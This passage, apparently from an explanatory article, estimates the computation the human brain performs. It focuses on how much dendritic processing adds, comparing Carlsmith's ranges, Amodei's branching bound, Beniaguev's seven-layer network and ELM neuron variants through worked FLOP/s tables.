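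These assumptions imply about 100 events per second at each connection, which is far too many. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1, partly because Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Using one event per second lowers Kurzweil's total a hundredfold, to $10^{17}$ calculations per second, without changing any assumptions about dendrites.

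In a 2015 blog post, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers objected to a simpler form of Kurzweil's method that multiplies neurons, synapses and a firing rate of about 200 spikes per second but leaves out dendrites. He argued that dendritic processing raises the brain's complexity by several orders of magnitude, and compared a neuron with dendritic spikes to a network with two convolutional layers. But a second layer adds few operations if each branch sums only its own inputs. He also put the average cerebellar neuron at about 25,000 synapses, whereas granule cells, which make up nearly all cerebellar neurons, typically have about four excitatory inputs. An estimate of dendritic computation based on the larger number would be far too high for most of the brain's neurons.

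In a 2008 study of whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation an emulation would need at different levels of biological detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their figures as $10^{18}$ FLOP/s for a spiking neural network and $10^{22}$ FLOP/s, 10,000 times as much, for a model that includes electrophysiology. An emulation has to reproduce a particular brain's activity, but a system that only has to perform the same tasks might need less detail.

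### A limit from the shape of the tree

According to Carlsmith, Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued for a much smaller allowance. Many kinds of dendritic computation amount to applying nonlinear functions to sums of some of the neuron's inputs. The dendritic tree's branching limits the number of these functions, because each junction merges at least two signals into one, so a tree with $n$ inputs has at most $n-1$ junctions.

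In Carlsmith's example, an addition costs 1 FLOP and a nonlinear function costs 10. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs then needs 1,000 FLOPs to add them and 10 for its output function, or 1,010 in total. If ten branches each handle 100 of the inputs, the cost becomes

$$10 \times (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1{,}120$$

where the last two terms are the additions and the output function at the soma. Each branch adds only 11 FLOPs. Even with 1,000 branches, one for every input, the extra cost is 11,000 FLOPs, about 11 times what the point neuron needs.

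The argument depends on each nonlinear function taking little compute and on the signal passing through few of them in a row. Feedback from dendritic spikes also complicates it, although the dendritic tree still limits how much the branches can affect one another. Carlsmith reports that several experts were sympathetic to the argument and that the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical. In notes published by Open Philanthropy, the neuroscientist Markus Meister made an even smaller allowance for dendrites. He suggested that two point neurons, one for the soma and basal dendrites and one for the apical tuft, capture a cortical pyramidal cell fairly well, which would only double the compute needed for a single point neuron.

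The 11-fold limit holds only if the model processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's budget for synapses instead counts an operation only when a spike arrives. If 1,000 inputs each receive one spike per second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond, and adding it costs 1 FLOP instead of 1,000. The branches may still need an update every millisecond. These are the costs in FLOPs per millisecond under three ways of counting:

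| Inputs processed | Branches updated | Point neuron | 100 branches | 1,000 branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every millisecond | Every millisecond | 1,010 | 2,110 | 12,010 |
| When a spike arrives | Every millisecond | 11 | 1,111 | 11,011 |
| When a spike arrives | When a spike arrives | 11 | 22 | 22 |

In the middle row, 1,000 branches multiply the computation by about 1,000 because the point neuron needs much less computation than before, while the branches need no more. In the last row, the branches only double the computation, because each spike affects one branch and the program can ignore the rest.

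The saving in the last row is realistic only if a branch behaves simply between spikes. A passive branch does, because its voltage decays predictably, but an NMDA spike lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and depends on the local voltage throughout. If every arriving spike meant that its branch needed updates for the next 50 milliseconds, about 49 out of 1,000 branches would need an update at any moment. Simulating the neuron would then take about 550 FLOPs per millisecond, 50 times as many as the point neuron.

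A program might also avoid deciding at every step whether the neuron fires. In notes that Open Philanthropy published, Christiano suggests collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then computing all its output spikes at once. Because the brain has many feedback loops, this period cannot be longer than the time a neuron's output takes to affect its own input.

### The cost of the seven-layer network

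The highest allowance based on a fitted model comes from Beniaguev and colleagues' network. Carlsmith assumed that each of its filters covers 35 milliseconds. The first layer applies 128 filters to 1,278 inputs, and each of the other six applies 128 filters to the 128 outputs of the layer below. The number of multiply-adds per millisecond is therefore

$$1{,}278 \times 35 \times 128 \;+\; 6 \times 128 \times 35 \times 128 \approx 9.2 \text{ million}$$

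At two FLOPs per multiply-add and 1,000 steps per second, one cell requires about $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s. A brain of $10^{11}$ such cells would require about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s.

Beniaguev and colleagues made the first layer's filters longer than the others, which could change the count. For example, with filters of 71 milliseconds in the first layer and 29 in the rest, the network would cover the same total period but need 58 per cent more operations than with filters of equal length. The number of weights gives a check that doesn't depend on filter lengths, because a convolutional network run continuously uses each weight once per time step. Spieler and colleagues put the network at about 10 million weights, which again gives about $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s per cell. Beniaguev also told Carlsmith that the estimate looked about right.

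The brain almost certainly does less useful computation than that. Carlsmith estimates that it can use at most about $2 \times 10^{20}$ molecules of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain would need at least ten ATP molecules to do work worth one FLOP. If so, its useful computation is equivalent to less than $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s, a hundredth of the network-based total. The difference would be overhead from imitating a neuron with a network badly suited to the job.

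### The same network with different multipliers

A per-neuron multiplier also needs a cost for the point neuron. With the seven-layer network's cost fixed at $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s, the multiplier can vary more than ten-thousandfold:

| Point neuron used for comparison | FLOP/s | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 synapses, a multiply-add at each every millisecond | 20 million | 900 |
| 1,278 inputs, a multiply-add at each every millisecond | 2.6 million | 7,200 |
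| One addition per arriving spike, 16,000 spikes per second | 16,000 | 1.1 million |
| One addition per arriving spike, 1,278 inputs at one spike per second | 1,278 | 14 million |

The strongest input in Beniaguev and colleagues' simulations is 16,000 spikes per second, and the last two rows leave out the small amount of computation needed for the leak and the threshold. The multiplier of 7,200 is the most consistent, because both neurons have the same inputs and update them at the same times. The multiplier of 14 million is 2,000 times larger because it compares 1,000 updates per second with one, and a multiply-add with a single addition. Neither difference is related to dendrites.

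Either multiplier gives the right total when applied to its own baseline. A brain of $10^{11}$ point neurons with 1,278 inputs each would need $2.6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s if every input were updated each millisecond, and $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ if only spikes were counted. Multiplying these by 7,200 and 14 million respectively gives $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s in both cases. Swapping the multipliers gives $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ and $9 \times 10^{17}$, which differ by a factor of four million. Anyone applying a published multiplier to an existing estimate of the brain's computation therefore has to check how synapses are counted in both the multiplier and the estimate.

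### Cheaper copies of the same cell

Skipping inputs that are silent is one of several changes that could reduce the computation the seven-layer network needs, since most inputs are silent in any given millisecond. Each arriving spike would then trigger 4,480 additions in the first layer (35 × 128). Even at 16,000 spikes per second, the first layer would need little computation, and the total for the network would fall about 2.6-fold. The total can't fall much further this way unless the hidden units are also often zero, because the other six layers still run every millisecond.

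Coarser time steps of 5 milliseconds would save more compute, because the network would run a fifth as often and its filters would need only a fifth as many weights to cover the same period. Compute would fall 25-fold, to about $7 \times 10^8$ FLOP/s per cell, assuming the coarser network could still predict the cell's output well enough. Most cortical pyramidal cells may not need timing finer than 5 milliseconds, although a network trained to place each spike in the right millisecond does.

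The largest saving comes from replacing the network with the ELM neuron. Simply multiplying its parameter count by 2,000 would give a rough cost, but the equations allow a better one. The version with 20 memory units feeds 1,278 synaptic traces and 20 memories into 40 hidden units, which then update the 20 memories and produce two outputs:

$$(1{,}278 + 20) \times 40 + 40 \times 20 + 20 \times 2 = 52{,}760$$

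That is the number of multiply-adds per millisecond. Updating the traces and memories adds roughly 4,000 FLOPs, so the cell requires about $1.1 \times 10^8$ FLOP/s, 170 times less than the seven-layer network.

The Branch-ELM sums its inputs into 45 branches first, which cuts the main calculation to 3,440 multiply-adds:

$$(45 + 20) \times 40 + 40 \times 20 + 20 \times 2 = 3{,}440$$

However, its 45 branches have 100 contacts each. Updating all 4,500 contacts takes about 18,000 FLOPs per millisecond, more than everything else combined, and brings the total to $2.5 \times 10^7$ FLOP/s. An estimate based on the parameter count alone would be $1.6 \times 10^7$ FLOP/s.

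A program can avoid most of this work without changing the result. All the synaptic traces decay with the same time constant of 5 milliseconds, and each branch adds them up, so the program can keep one decaying total per branch and add each spike to it on arrival. At 16,000 spikes per second, with each input contacting three or four branches, simulating the whole neuron then takes about $7.3 \times 10^6$ FLOP/s.

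The choice of cells matters too. Scaling up to $10^{11}$ neurons treats every granule cell as a layer 5 pyramidal cell. The table therefore also gives totals for the roughly 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex:

| Copy of the layer 5 cell | FLOP/s per cell | $10^{11}$ neurons | 16 billion cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{20}$ |
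| Seven-layer network, silent inputs skipped | $7.0 \times 10^{9}$ | $7.0 \times 10^{20}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ |
| ELM neuron | $1.1 \times 10^{8}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Branch-ELM, all contacts updated every millisecond | $2.5 \times 10^{7}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Branch-ELM, spikes added on arrival | $7.3 \times 10^{6}$ | $7.3 \times 10^{17}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ |

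The total falls about 15,000-fold from the top left of the table to the bottom right, although every row describes a similarly accurate copy of the same simulated cell. Adding the granule cells back would barely change the totals. Each would need about 21,000 FLOP/s if it used a simple spiking model and four inputs updated every millisecond. At that rate, all 69 billion neurons of the cerebellum would need about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, around 1 per cent of the lowest cortical total. Purkinje cells would each need more, but they are a tiny share of those neurons.

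The Branch-ELM also shows how misleading a multiplier can be. If both models update every input each millisecond, it needs about 10 times as much compute as a point neuron, close to what Amodei's argument would allow. If both add spikes only when they arrive, it needs about 460 times as much. The Branch-ELM uses less than a third as much compute in the second case, but its multiplier is much larger because the point neuron's compute falls even more. An allowance of 460 operations per arriving spike is also not far from Kurzweil's 1,000.

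Other choices would raise these estimates. The simulated cell had 1,278 inputs instead of about 10,000 synapses. Giving the seven-layer network a separate input for every synapse would require about five times as many FLOP/s, but the same change would barely affect the Branch-ELM if it added spikes as they arrived. Greater accuracy also takes more computation. If the largest model in the 2026 scaling study by Spieler, Martius and Levina, with 100 memory units, kept the same proportions as the original Branch-ELM, it would need about $10^8$ FLOP/s, some 14 times as much as the original, to remove about a fifth of the remaining shortfall in AUC.

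### Carlsmith's range for firing decisions

Carlsmith estimates the compute for synapses and firing decisions separately. A firing decision is the process that turns a neuron's synaptic inputs into output spikes, including any dendritic computation. Although synapses far outnumber neurons, firing decisions could still be a significant share of the total. The synapse estimate counts only arriving spikes, about one per second or fewer at each synapse, while each neuron's firing decision may have to be computed 1,000 times per second or more.

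Carlsmith compares four main models for $10^{11}$ neurons:

| Model of each neuron | FLOPs per step | Time step | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit that replaces negative sums with zero | 1 | 10 ms | $10^{13}$ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | $10^{15}$ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model with one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | $10^{17}$ |
| Seven-layer network | $10^7$ | 1 ms | $10^{21}$ |

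Eugene Izhikevich's model has two equations and reproduces many firing patterns that a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron cannot. The last row is rounded down from $2 \times 10^{21}$.

Carlsmith also estimated the computation needed for the compartmental simulation that the seven-layer network copies, and arrived at a very tentative $10^{24}$ FLOP/s for the whole brain. This estimate multiplies the network's FLOP/s by about 1,000, because an early preprint reported that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation. But running time depends on hardware and software as well as the number of operations, so the network's speed does not prove that it uses fewer operations. If each of the cell's 639 segments needed as many FLOP/s as a one-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model, the simulation would need about $8 \times 10^8$ FLOP/s per cell, less than the network. Synapses, extra channels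 and smaller time steps would raise this figure, perhaps substantially, but $10^{24}$ could still be far too high.

For firing decisions, Carlsmith chose a range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, which excludes estimates based on the seven-layer network. Even the Hodgkin–Huxley model seemed to him more than the brain's tasks require, partly because simpler models had predicted the behaviour of real neurons fairly well. In the most relevant example, Naud and colleagues (2014) injected fluctuating currents into both the soma and the apical dendrite of layer 5 cells in slices. A two-compartment model predicted spike times with 72 per cent of the accuracy that the cells' own reliability allowed, compared with up to 76 per cent in similar experiments that injected current only at the soma.

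Complicated dendritic machinery can also carry out a simple operation. Carlsmith describes a locust neuron, used to avoid collisions, whose dendrites and cell body seem to compute logarithms, a sum and a product. A program could calculate these without simulating any ion channels.

These successes may not be representative, because results on cells that simple models fit are easier to publish. Many of the tests also bypass the dendrites by injecting current at the soma. Open Philanthropy's interview notes record wide disagreement among experts. Konrad Kording thought that a neuron might be equivalent to a three-layer network that trains itself internally, which would raise the total to about $10^{20}$ multiplications per second. The computational neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought that nobody could yet set any limit on the biological detail required.

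Carlsmith thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions, but gave the seven-layer result little weight, partly because a smaller network might model the neuron equally well. The ELM neuron later showed that a smaller network could. Simulating every cortical neuron with a Branch-ELM would take about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, or about $8 \times 10^{16}$ with the smallest successful version, which has 5,329 parameters. The top of Carlsmith's range came from a model without dendrites but was meant to cover their computation too. By this count, it is roughly enough to run these compact models for the whole cortex.

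Carlsmith cites several experts who expected learning to roughly double the computation, as it does in artificial networks that learn from their errors. But Bicknell and Häusser's learning rule uses the local voltage at each synapse, which the Branch-ELM does not calculate. If real synapses learn similarly, a model would have to track voltages throughout the dendritic tree, even where a much simpler calculation predicts the neuron's spikes.
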